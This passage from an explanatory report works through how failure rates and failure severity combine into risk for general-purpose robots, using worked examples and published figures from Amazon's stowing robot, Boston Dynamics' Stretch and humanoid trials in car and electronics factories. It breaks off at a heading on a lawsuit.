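# Failure rate and failure severity in deciding whether general-purpose robots can work alongside people

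## How failure rate and severity combine into risk

An industrial robot is usually a motor-driven arm that repeats one programmed movement, such as welding a seam or spraying a car door. Factories had about five million of them in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories traditionally protect people from these robots with a workcell, a work area surrounded by barriers that keep people out while the robot moves.

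A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks, including ones its makers had not chosen when they built it. It may walk on two legs or be an arm on a cart. Much of the work people want it to do is now done by hand in rooms designed for people, where a barrier would often get in the way. A success rate measures how often the robot fails but not what its failures do to people nearby, and whether it can work without a barrier depends on both.

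The movements of such a robot usually come from a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes what these networks have shown they can do from how reliable they are in use, where they meet endless variation and situations unlike their training data, and small errors compound. An engineer who programs a welding arm can list most of the ways it might go wrong, but such a list is harder to write for a learned policy because nobody wrote down its movements. Every calculation below starts from a list of this kind.

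At the end of 2026, general-purpose robots work mostly in trials and narrow jobs. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and that about 30% went into real-world work. The warehouse and factory deployments he names each cover one task in one controlled area. These figures don't show how many robots work behind barriers, but Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects the general move out of cages to happen in the next 18 months, with safety standards for it far from ready.

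### Counting failures

The failure rate is how often something goes wrong, per attempt or per hour of operation. The hourly rate is the chance of failure per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per hour. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts and makes 50 attempts an hour fails 0.05 times an hour, or once every 20 hours. If the robot's pace doubles and its success rate stays the same, its failures per hour double.

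Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. It also matters whether the 99% refers to each movement or the whole task. If a task takes 20 movements in a row and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), a reissue of an international guide to risk assessment, advises relating any probability to a base, such as a unit of time, an activity or the lifetime of the machine.

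Failures also differ in their consequences. A recoverable failure harms nothing and the robot can try again, as when the gripper closes on air and the arm backs off and reaches a second time. A dangerous failure leaves people unprotected from injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. A heavy box falling onto a walkway is a dangerous failure even if the walkway happens to be empty. Some failures are neither recoverable nor dangerous. A crushed parcel costs money and injures nobody, but a second attempt won't repair it. Some failures require an intervention, an occasion when a person must pause, reset or help the robot.

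Safety engineers already count dangerous failures separately from failures in general. Lundteigen, in a university course text on machinery safety, lists two measures of how long a component lasts. One is the number of cycles after which 10% of a tested batch has failed. The other is the number after which 10% has failed dangerously. A switch that wears out by jamming in the "off" position may have a short life by the first measure but a very long one by the second.

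Severity is how much harm or cost one failure causes. For harm to people, ISO (2025), in its draft revision of the basic international standard for safe machine design (ISO 12100), suggests the grades slight, serious and death, and says the designer can also consider whether one event could hurt several people. The draft was open for public comment until 14 September 2026, according to the German standards institute's notice, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026). ISO requires designers to consider the worst harm that can realistically occur, even when it is not very probable. The limit to realistic harm matters because, as the Indian guide points out, a cut can kill if it turns septic, and a designer who graded every sharp edge as lethal would learn nothing from the grades. The guide's solution is to estimate the risk for several severities and use the highest result.

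Exposure is the share of time a person spends where a failure could hurt them. The thresholds used in practice are low. In one of the guide's sample methods, a worker who enters the danger area more than twice a shift, or spends more than 15 minutes there in total, falls in the higher of two exposure classes.

An exposed person may still get out of the way. The same method allows for this only if the moving part travels at less than 0.25 metres per second and the worker knows the risk, can notice it and can react. A load that slips from a height of one metre reaches the floor in under half a second, at more than 4 metres per second.

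A safety function is a part of the control system that exists only to prevent injury, such as by stopping the robot when a person comes near. Engineers give each safety function a performance level, from a to e, based on how rarely it fails dangerously per hour. With a reliable safety function, a learned policy can make mistakes fairly often near people, because an injury would require a mistake and a failed stop at the same moment.

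### Two formulas

For money, the calculation is an ordinary expected value. List the kinds of failure, multiply the probability of each by what it costs, add up the products, and multiply by the number of attempts:

expected cost per year = attempts per year × (p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the chance per attempt of the first kind of failure and c₁ is its severity, and so on for the other kinds. A common minor failure and a rare severe one can add the same amount to the total risk.

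For injury there is a separate calculation at each level of severity:

injuries per year = dangerous failures per year × chance that someone is exposed × chance that they cannot avoid harm

ISO divides risk into the same parts, the severity of harm and its probability, which depends on exposure, the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Because these three factors multiply, their product is zero if any of them is zero. A barrier reduces exposure, slow movement makes harm easier to avoid, and better engineering of the robot reduces dangerous failures.

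The middle factor should be the chance that someone is within reach when the failure happens, which can be far from the average over the day. Suppose a person is within reach 5% of the time, but half of all dropped loads happen while that person is clearing a jam. The right figure is then 50%, and using 5% would understate the injuries tenfold. This seems a real concern with learned policies, because the network may have had little training on scenes where a person leans into the camera's view.

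Few people have measured numbers to put into these formulas. The Indian guide describes real data on the probability of an incident as rare, and most of its methods use classes or scores instead. One method scores exposure, the probability of a hazardous event and the difficulty of avoidance, then adds the three scores. The underlying quantities multiply, but adding points on the exposure scale has much the same effect, because each extra point stands for contact roughly 14 to 26 times as frequent. The other two scales have only verbal descriptions, and the total is no more exact than the judgement of the people who chose the scores.

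An American guideline for industrial robots, TR R15.306, goes further by leaving out how often the robot fails. Occupational Health & Safety (2018) lists its criteria as the severity of the injury, the exposure and the chance of avoidance. Assessors assume that the hazardous event will happen and work out how bad it would be. This is cautious, and presumably practical where nobody has trustworthy failure data. Under this method, raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% would not change its assessed risk.

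### Robots A and B

Take two invented robots that lift loads from a shelf to a conveyor, each making 100,000 attempts a year over 2,000 working hours.

Robot A succeeds at 99.9% of its 100,000 tasks a year, so it fails 100 times. Ninety-nine of those failures are harmless, but in the other one it drops its load where people stand. Robot B succeeds at 95% of the same number of tasks, so it fails 5,000 times a year, each time by stopping with the object in its hand.

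In this example, a harmless failure costs $4 in lost time, and a dropped load costs $500 in broken goods. Someone is standing in the drop area a quarter of the time. That person fails to get out of the way in four cases out of five and suffers a serious injury, such as a broken foot.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.9% | 95% |
| Failures per year | 100 | 5,000 |
| Failures per hour | 0.05 | 2.5 |
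| Dangerous failures per year | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost of failures per year, injuries left out | $896 | $20,000 |
| Expected serious injuries per year | 0.2 | 0 |

A succeeds far more often than B and costs about $19,000 a year less to run, but it seriously injures someone about once every five years. A company with 50 such robots should expect about ten serious injuries a year. B is a nuisance, but unlike A in its current form, it can work beside people. This difference doesn't show up in the average because dangerous failures make up only 1 in 100 of A's failures and 1 in 100,000 of its attempts.

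The zero in B's column is reasonable if B can put the object down and try again by itself. But if each stop needs a person to intervene, 5,000 stops come to 20 a shift, and at two minutes each a person spends about 167 hours a year within reach of the robot, or about 8% of its working time. B has no dangerous failures by stipulation, but a real robot that stopped this often would have a few, perhaps an unexpected restart with someone's hand in the gripper, and its frequent harmless failures would expose people to them. ISO lists reliable equipment among the ways to limit exposure, apparently for this reason. It also warns that people bypass protective measures that slow production, and 20 stops a shift would give them a motive to do so.

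A high rate of recoverable failures can still lead to injuries, because people approach the robot to help it. A designer can prevent these injuries by having the robot recover on its own or by making sure it cannot move while someone is near.

### Averages and limits

B's 5,000 stops average out well. If they happen independently, chance will move the yearly total by about 140 either way in most years, or about $550 on a bill of $20,000. The company can budget for that cost and set it against what the robot earns. Because the company takes both the losses and the gains, a good month makes up for a bad one.

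A's injuries do not behave like this, because each one happens in full to one person. In about four years out of five, a single robot A hurts no one, and its owner may come to think of it as safe. ISO warns designers not to take an empty accident record as proof of low risk. Then in some year one worker is seriously injured. The loads that A moved without trouble in other years do not compensate that worker, who received none of the savings.

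A company could still put a price on the injury and include it in the average. In the example, A saves $19,104 and causes 0.2 injuries a year, so a company that priced a serious injury below about $96,000 would choose A. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem with this method is that a faster robot or more expensive labour would justify more broken feet.

Machine safety practice rules out that trade by setting a limit on the risk of serious injury. ISO tells designers to put safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. More output therefore cannot make up for a shortfall in safety. A buyer following this order first checks whether each robot would keep the risk of injury below the limit where it will be used, then compares costs only among the robots that do.

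The limit on tolerable risk is above zero, and cost helps set it. ISO accepts that every machine leaves some risk, and says risk is usually tolerable once further measures that are feasible, including financially, would not reduce it significantly. Lundteigen's text has the related British-style formula "as low as reasonably practicable". (Regulators also set figures for the yearly risk of death that one person may bear, which is a matter for the law.) Cost can therefore count against a further safety measure that would achieve very little, which is a much narrower role than letting profit offset injuries. Everyday practice also allows some trade-offs between kinds of harm. For example, a sample matrix in the Indian guide gives the same grade, medium, to a nearly certain minor injury and an unlikely death.

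These risks depend on where the robot works. If A works in a workcell, the chance that someone is standing under the load falls to nearly zero, A's injuries fall with it, and A, at $896, is clearly better than B, at $20,000. Someone still has to go in when A leaves a box on the floor. If the gate has an interlock, a device that brings the robot to a safe state when the gate opens, that person's safety depends on the interlock, whose failure rate is unrelated to A's 99.9%.

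## Amazon's stowing robot: an 86% success rate in commercial use

Much like robot B, a warehouse robot that Amazon uses fails often, usually with the object still in its grip. Its job is stowing, or putting newly arrived goods into storage. Amazon keeps these goods in pods, which are tall fabric bookcases divided into small bins. Mobile robots carry each pod to a station, where someone has to find room for a new item among those already in a bin. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Stow* that people do this more than 14 billion times a year.

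The work is hard to automate because a single warehouse can hold over a million different products and new ones keep arriving. Elastic bands across the front of each bin stop items from falling out while the pod moves, but they hide part of the contents from the cameras.

In the robotic version, a person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor, which takes it to a wall of 32 storage slots. One person supplies three robots. Cameras photograph the pod, and software matches an item in the wall to a bin that seems to have room. One machine hooks the elastic bands aside while a robot arm brings the item, held between two paddles. The arm can push the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminium plank before a small conveyor belt on each paddle feeds the item into the bin.

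Amazon's stowing robot does one job with specialized tools, so it isn't a general-purpose robot. Engineers programmed its movements and used neural networks mainly to interpret camera images. Its record is still useful for judging general-purpose robots because its makers counted harmless and costly failures separately in a working warehouse.

### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Hudson and colleagues analysed the robots' most recent 100,000 attempts, with human observers labelling the outcome of each. The robots stowed the item correctly in 85.86%. Another 9.31% were unproductive, a recoverable failure in which the item did not go in but stayed safely in the gripper.

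The remaining 4.83% of attempts ended in defects, which someone has to fix. In 3.77% of attempts, an item fell to the floor, either the new one or one already in the bin. The robot damaged goods in 0.24%. The other 0.82% had problems such as an item sticking out of its bin or bands that did not close properly, which can cause trouble once the pod moves.

Success depended heavily on how full the bin was. About 80% of attempts were inserts into space already free. The rest were sweeps, in which the robot first uses the plank to push the bin's contents to one side.

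| | Free-space inserts | Bin sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 79,795 | 20,204 |
| Successful | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Unproductive | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defects | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Average time when successful | 10.9 s | 13.7 s |
| Average time when unproductive | 18.2 s | 19.7 s |

Many sweeps fail because the plank cannot get between the bin wall and an item pressed against it. Soft items can also fold around the plank, keeping its force sensor from detecting the wall, and heavy items may not move far enough. In one case, a clear plastic pack half hidden behind the lip of the bin made everything else jam.

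In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. The robots were about 8% slower, but they are meant to run for more than 20 hours a day. Hudson and colleagues give no figures for how often people drop or damage things, so it is not clear whether the robots do so more often, or by how much.

A robot that successfully stows 224 items an hour makes about 260 attempts. Each hour it has roughly 24 harmless failures and 10 drops, and it damages something about every hour and a half. Amazon was expanding the system at these failure rates.

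### Why most failures cost only time

An unproductive attempt is cheap because the robot usually detects the problem before it lets go of the item. The sequence is as follows.

1. As the gripper closes on the item, it measures the item's width.
2. During a sweep, a force sensor at the base of the plank registers contact with the goods and the bin wall. The software limits how hard the plank pushes, and records how much space the push has opened up.
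3. The software compares that space with the width of the item. If the gap is too small, the robot does not try to insert it.
4. If the gap is large enough, the belts feed the item into the bin while the paddles gradually close behind it. A belt that stalls suggests that the item has hit something.
5. The software checks how far the paddles have closed. If they are still about as far apart as the item is wide, the item is still between them.
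6. In that case the belts run backwards and pull the item in again. Another conveyor returns it to the storage wall to wait for a different bin.

The measurement from a failed sweep also helps with the next attempt. Camera-only estimates of the available space were 36 millimetres too low on average, while estimates that also used earlier force measurements were off by less than a millimetre on average. Individual estimates still varied widely with both methods.

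Most of the drops happen when these checks miss something. The paddles flex by up to about 2 millimetres, so a gripper holding an item that thin looks much like an empty one. Soft items give unreliable force readings. Hudson and colleagues describe a toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor after the robot had released it. They expect the robot will need vision as well as touch during insertion.

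People also prevent some of the worst outcomes. The person at the conveyor keeps liquids out of the system, so a dropped item is unlikely to become a spill. The planning software does not put heavy items high in a pod.

### Choosing attempts by estimated risk

The robot could fail less often if it attempted only easy inserts, but it would then send away many pods that still had usable space. Each change of pod takes about six seconds, during which the robot stores nothing. The planning software therefore weighs the chance that an attempt will fail against how much the attempt would add to the number of items stored per hour.

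Suppose the robot has stored N items in T seconds. An attempt succeeds with probability p and takes t₁ seconds if it succeeds or t₀ seconds if it fails. The expected rate after the attempt is

p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

The planner looks for the combination of item, bin and movement that raises this figure most, so it accepts a lower chance of success when the robot has been working slowly. One example is a sweep that lasts 13.7 seconds if it works and 19.7 seconds if it fails. When the robot has been storing 224 items an hour, the sweep raises the expected rate only if its chance of success is above about 89%, but a 66% chance is enough when crowded pods have slowed the robot to 150 items an hour.

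For the 100,000 attempts, the robots used a simpler planner, which ranked the types of movement by their past success and tried to put the largest item into the smallest space that would take it. A newer version uses decision trees trained on earlier attempts to estimate p and the two times separately for each possible attempt. To collect training data, the system relaxes its margins or picks a movement at random up to 5% of the time. This is reasonable when a failure usually wastes about 20 seconds, but it would be much harder to justify if the load could fall on someone.

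Hudson and colleagues compared the two planners in an A/B test, randomly assigning each pod that arrived at one station to one of them. The old planner handled 695 pods at 307.6 items an hour, and the new one handled 227 pods at 326. These figures give a gain of about 6%, though Hudson and colleagues report about 7% in the text. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the new planner were no faster. The published test results cover speed but not drops or damage.

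That omission matters because the formula has only two outcomes, success and failure. A drop and a harmless return to the storage wall both count as failures and differ only in how long they take. In free-space inserts, attempts that ended in a defect took 10.2 seconds on average, while unproductive ones took 18.2, presumably because returning the item takes time. A drop therefore reduces items per hour less than a harmless return does.

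### What the failures cost

The expected-cost formula gives a different ranking. Amazon has not published what each outcome costs, so these prices are invented: ten cents for about 20 seconds of lost time, a dollar for someone to pick up and return a dropped item, two dollars to find and correct another defect, and $40 for a damaged product, including replacing it and handling any customer complaint.

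| Outcome | Number in 100,000 attempts | Invented cost each | Total | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive | 9,311 | $0.10 | $931 | 6% |
| Dropped item | 3,767 | $1 | $3,767 | 23% |
| Other defect | 819 | $2 | $1,638 | 10% |
| Damage | 244 | $40 | $9,760 | 61% |
| All failures | 14,141 | | $16,096 | 100% |

Damage accounts for less than 2% of the failures but most of their cost. If the other costs stay the same, damage remains the largest cost as long as a damaged product costs more than about $15. For cheaper products, drops would cost more in total.

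At the prices in the table, cutting unproductive attempts from 9.31% to 3% would save about $630 and could raise the success rate by more than six percentage points. Halving the damage would save $4,880 but raise the success rate by only about a tenth of a point. Choosing between the two improvements by success rate would therefore favor the one that saves less money.

The elastic bands are a real example of this conflict. They did not open completely in 4.8% of attempts. The robot went ahead anyway, because 60% of these attempts still worked and trying took only one to four more seconds. But a caught band can fling the item back out, and failures to open the bands caused 19% of all drops, or about 716. With the invented prices, giving up on all 4,800 of these attempts would waste at most $480 of time and avoid $716 of drops. Hudson and colleagues say that the robot's behaviour when the bands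 don't open fully has to change as the system grows, and they are developing a model to decide when it should give up.

They also write that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very low, but they don't say how low. If the robot handled 80% of Amazon's 14 billion stows a year, it would damage around 30 million items a year at its present rate. More than a quarter of the damage comes from items hitting the floor, so preventing drops would reduce both failures and damage. Another 14% is to books, whose pages fold back against neighbouring items, and 10% is to light boxes crushed by a gripper that squeezes everything with the same force.

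The published targets are to stow 300 items an hour, be able to stow 80% of the products in the warehouse, and keep unproductive attempts to about 3%. There is no published target for drops or damage, although the team says that further growth will require "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects". Amazon sets these targets itself and uses its own observers' labels to check whether the robot meets them. This seems reasonable as long as the only losses are time and goods.

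### Vulcan in 2026

Amazon unveiled the technology in 2025 under the name Vulcan, which covers both stowing items in bins and picking them out. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Vulcan was working at warehouses in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany, and could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores. Amazon says that Vulcan's sense of touch lets it "stop short of doing any damage". The force sensor is meant to do this, but the robot still damaged goods in 244 of the 100,000 attempts.

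Picking failures have different consequences. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives results for Vulcan from the first three months of 2025. The robot removed the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. For about 19.4% of requests, it made no attempt because the software could not plan a way to get the item out and passed the job to a person. If both figures describe the same batch of requests, the robot completed about 73% of them. A failure doesn't necessarily break anything, but the whole pod may have to make another trip to a human worker, which adds to the traffic on the warehouse floor.

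The same article reports an October 2026 Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president for robotics at Amazon. By then Amazon had more than a million robots, mostly for moving things around, and only a few thousand arms that handle goods directly. It expected to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website, announced another system, made up of several coordinated arms, but a note added in February 2026 says that Amazon no longer uses it in its operations.

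### Stretch and its fallen boxes

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads cardboard boxes from trailers and shipping containers. It is an arm with a vacuum gripper on a wheeled base the size of a pallet. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the robots together now unload about 800,000 boxes a week. One robot moves 600 to 800 an hour, according to Boston Dynamics' *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput* (2026). A second generation can reach 1,000, though Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) notes that this depends heavily on the boxes' weight and how regularly they are stacked.

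None of these figures is a failure rate. Unloading fifty million boxes could have involved a thousand drops or a million. Boston Dynamics gives customers a dashboard that tracks dropped boxes, but its brochure does not give the number.

Picking one box can dislodge others, and Stretch retrieves the fallen ones by itself. According to a Boston Dynamics article on the recovery method, the robot used to back up and take new pictures to find them, but it now saves time by locating them with the laser scanners on its base. Stretch can therefore usually recover from a box falling on the trailer floor, whereas a person has to pick up items that fall on the floor at Amazon.

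However, the box may weigh up to 23 kilograms. The robot can recover easily from the box's fall because nobody is standing in the trailer. If a worker were beside the stack, the same fall would be a dangerous failure.

### Where the people are

Boston Dynamics keeps people away from Stretch with equipment that does not depend on how well the robot grips boxes. Boston Dynamics (2023) describes a safety system mounted on the conveyor and, for some types of conveyor, a folding fence. Both are meant to protect people unloading other trailers by hand at neighbouring doors. If a person enters the work zone, the robot goes into a safe mode, according to Beckhoff's *Stretch from Boston Dynamics puts mobile robots at the forefront* (2023). Beckhoff supplies the safety components and says they can support safety functions up to performance level d, the second-highest grade. Warehouse staff do come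 close to Stretch when they manually drive it into and out of trailers, as Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL* reports.

Amazon's stowing robots stand in workcells, where a conveyor brings them items that a person has checked. People have so little contact with the robots that a 14% failure rate need not injure anyone. The robots may also prevent some injuries. People use step ladders to reach the top bins, and Hudson and colleagues estimate that robots filling only the top rows would make the ladders unnecessary and speed up human stowing by 4.5%. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* adds that leaving the high and low bins to Vulcan should spare workers some of the bending and stretching that can cause strain injuries.

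Someone still has to collect what the robot drops. At ten drops an hour, a worker who made a separate one-minute visit for each item would spend about ten minutes of every hour beside the robot. The study doesn't describe the clean-up routine or the safety functions, and it contains no injury figures.

The 100,000 attempts also amount to only about 380 hours of work for one robot. That is enough to measure the rate of drops, which happen ten times an hour, but not the rate of an injury that might happen once in several years.

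## Humanoids on car assembly lines: when 99% is the minimum

Amazon can run a stowing robot that fails in 14% of attempts because an item that doesn't fit into one bin can wait for another. A car assembly line gives each station a fixed time per car, and a part that isn't in place by then delays neighboring stations. Car factories therefore require much higher success rates. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the 2025 target for a humanoid robot was a success rate above 99%.

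The robot was Figure 02, a two-legged machine from the Californian company Figure AI. The company wants its robots to do many kinds of work in factories and homes, but at BMW Figure 02 did only one job.

### Three parts every 84 seconds

In the plant's body shop, industrial arms weld sheet-metal parts into the car's structure. Someone first has to take the parts from racks or bins and place them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the humanoid took over this step. It loaded three parts per cycle, with 2 seconds to place a part to within 5 millimetres. The cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading after the fixture's door opened.

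Figure AI's robots were still slower than that in November 2024, when BimmerLife (2024) reported up to 1,000 placements a day and a cycle that had to become four minutes shorter to meet production standards. In February 2025 Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, only one robot at a time practised picking up and placing parts, outside production hours, and that a single robot then did the same task during production. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the whole project used two robots.

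Figure AI tracked cycle time, accuracy and the number of interventions. Accuracy was the percentage of cycles in which all three parts were loaded correctly, with a target above 99% per shift. The target for interventions was zero per shift.

By the end of the project the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Figure AI, which set the limits on failure and counted the failures itself, published those totals but not the robots' accuracy or the number of interventions, an omission that Assembly Magazine also pointed out. In early 2026 BMW Group repeated the totals in a press release and said the robots had worked "safely" and delivered "measurable added value", but did not give the measurements. BMW has since started a second project with Figure AI, which suggests that the results were acceptable, but a carmaker might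 also continue with a robot that missed its targets and was improving.

The totals allow a rough check of the robot's speed. At three parts per load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one load every 150 seconds, but the required cycle was 84 seconds. At the required pace, the robot would have completed about 53,600 loads in that time. This doesn't prove the robot was slow, because the hours may include practice runs, waiting for the line, or the early months before it reached full speed. But these totals can't show that it kept up with the line.

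The most common hardware failure was in the forearm, where Figure AI had packed a wrist with three directions of movement into a small space that was hard to cool. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the moving cables and the circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Each motor controller now communicates directly with the main computer. Figure AI describes hardware failures as "minimal" but doesn't give a number or say what the robot did when a forearm failed. The robot's response affects how serious a failure is, because a wrist that locks while the hand is holding a part causes a delay, while a hand that opens as the robot walks drops a sharp-edged piece of metal.

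### What 99% means over a shift

A ten-hour shift holds about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. A robot that loads correctly in 99% of cycles still gets about four loads wrong per shift. Because a load counts as correct only if all three parts are in place, reaching 99% requires placing each part correctly about 99.7% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

A shift with four failed loads can meet the target of zero interventions only if the robot notices and corrects its own mistakes, or if someone can fix the part without stopping the robot. If a part is askew on the fixture and a person has to stop the robot to straighten it, the failed load is also an intervention. Meeting the accuracy target is therefore not enough to make the robot independent of people. Nearly all of its remaining failures must also be recoverable.

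The problem grows when several such stations follow one another. If a car body passes through ten stations and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 90% of bodies come through without a fault (0.99^10). In a ten-hour shift, about 41 bodies would need attention. For 99% of bodies to come through all ten stations without a fault, each station would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time, or fail less than once every two shifts.

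An assembly line also multiplies the time lost to failures. Suppose each failure takes two minutes to fix. Ten robots that work independently, as in a warehouse, each lose an average of 1.2 seconds per cycle (1% of 120 seconds), so each completes about 423 cycles in a shift instead of 429. If the ten robots are instead on a line with no spare units waiting between them, a stop at one station stops them all. Each cycle then takes an average of 84 + 10 × 1.2 = 96 seconds, and the whole line completes about 375 units. At the same failure rate, the line loses about 54 units a shift, while each independent robot loses about 6 cycles.

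Factories reduce this loss by keeping a few units in a buffer between stations. When the buffer is full, the next station can keep working while someone clears the fault. Amazon's storage wall does much the same for the stowing robot. But car bodies are large, so buffers for them take up a lot of floor space.

An unnoticed misplaced part can be worse than a stopped line, because the welding arms may join it in the wrong position and a weld is hard to undo. Fixtures often have sensors that confirm each part is in place before welding starts, so that a bad load causes a delay rather than a spoiled assembly. Neither company has said how the Spartanburg fixture detected bad loads, so it isn't clear whether the 99% target was meant to limit delays or spoiled assemblies.

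### Xiaomi's nuts and other trials

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, did publish a success rate in March 2026, for a trial in its Beijing car factory where a humanoid fitted self-tapping nuts onto magnetic pins for three hours without a break. Holm (2026) reports in *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 16,000 Units in 2025* that the robot kept to the line's 76-second cycle and succeeded on both sides of the workpiece 90.2% of the time. That means it failed in about 14 of the roughly 142 cycles that fit in three hours.

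With so few cycles, chance could have moved the result by about five percentage points either way. Even so, it is far below 99%, which would have meant one or two failures. At the same rate, the robot would fail about 46 times over a ten-hour shift. If ten stations in a row worked at 90.2%, only 36% of units would be finished without a fault.

Holm argues that such a robot creates "a babysitting job", and he includes half a worker's time in its cost, or about $80,000 a year. But by his own figures, an eight-hour shift would bring about 37 failures, and correcting them at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, or 15% of the shift. Counting half a worker is fair only if the person can do little else between failures, which may be true when one comes every 13 minutes and the next cycle starts within 76 seconds. Even 15% of the shift matters for safety, because it is nearly twice the exposure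 that robot B's stops caused in the earlier example.

In April 2026 Holm wrote that no maker had publicly shown 99% for a humanoid in an uncontrolled production setting. By July there was a better result from electronics manufacturing. PIABOT Robotics reported that its G2 robot had completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a large Chinese manufacturer, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A robot with a 99% success rate would have made about 23 errors in that many tasks, so the G2 was clearly above 99% on this job. However, it did only one kind of task, at about 12.6 seconds each, on one day. The rate could be different with another part or a dusty camera, and the same article lists reflections and dust among the things that disrupt robots' perception in factories.

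Clothing factories seem to accept lower success rates than car plants. A mishandled piece of cloth costs little and doesn't delay a car body. The sewing technology company Aitu told People's Daily that, for one type of product and fabric, its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing passes inspection. If the two rates multiply, about 95% of attempts end in an acceptable piece. Aitu still expects the robot to pay for itself in about 18 months.

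The most recent car factory result comes from Google DeepMind, which announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a learned policy, in November 2026 and tested it on Apollo 2 humanoids made by the American company Apptronik. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) reports that the robots worked at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took parts such as metal brackets from mixed bins and put them into other bins in the order the line would need them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model tracked the task's progress. The success rate was 96%.

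Google describes the trial as a proof of concept and has not said how long it lasted, how many parts the robots handled or how fast they worked. It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single parts or whole bins. If it refers to parts, a bin with 20 parts would be completely right only 44% of the time, whereas 96% of whole bins would mean the robots were very accurate.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Time per cycle | Failures in a ten-hour shift |
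|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal (target) | 99% | 84 s | 4 |
| Xiaomi's humanoid, fitting nuts | 90.2% | 76 s | 46 |
| Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorting parts | 96% | not published | unknown |
| PIABOT G2, electronics | 100% of 2,283 tasks | 12.6 s | none in eight hours |

Of the four rows, only the first has a stated limit, and it is the only one without a published result.

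### A slower job with more people around

Figure AI's next job at BMW resembles the one at Mercedes-Benz. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that Figure 03 would work in logistics at Spartanburg, where parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot sorts them into a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the workers who fit the parts. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and gives no success rate, speed or number of interventions.

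The trolley acts as a buffer, so if the robot drops a bracket or needs a second attempt, the line can keep running as long as the trolley is full when the vehicle comes for it. A failed grasp is therefore less serious here than at the welding fixture. A part in the wrong slot may be more serious, because it travels to the line, where a worker either finds it or fits it to the wrong car. This job could tolerate a lower rate of successful grasps than the welding job, but probably not a lower rate of correctly filled trolleys.

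The risk to people, however, may have grown. BMW chose the body shop for the first trial because it was already highly automated, and transport robots deliver almost all the material there. Figure 03 works in an assembly and logistics hall, where people fit parts by hand. It also pulls a large metal cart while it steps and shifts its balance. If it lost control of a loaded cart, it could hit someone, whereas misplacing a bracket harms nobody. Adcock says the new model has soft components designed for safety. Neither company has published how hard the robot can hit a person or how it keeps its distance from people.

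Even for the first job, there is little public information about how exposed people were to the humanoid. The BMW spokesperson told Fortune that the fixture stood inside a contained workcell with the welding robots. A Figure AI video from the time shows the humanoid fetching parts from a mobile shelf and carrying them to the cell. The barrier therefore protected people from the welding arms, but there is no public record of whether anything separated them from the humanoid, which stood where a worker would otherwise have stood. BMW Group says only that the project involved its occupational safety staff from an early stage.

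To choose robots, BMW first assesses them on paper, then tests them in a laboratory on real BMW tasks, deploys them briefly in a plant, and finally runs a pilot. AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the Swedish company Hexagon, has been going through these stages at BMW's Leipzig plant, with a pilot in battery assembly and component manufacturing planned from summer 2026. BMW refers to "maturity and industrialisation criteria" for its suppliers but has not published what failure rate or level of risk would stop a robot from moving to the next stage.

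### The Gruendel lawsuit

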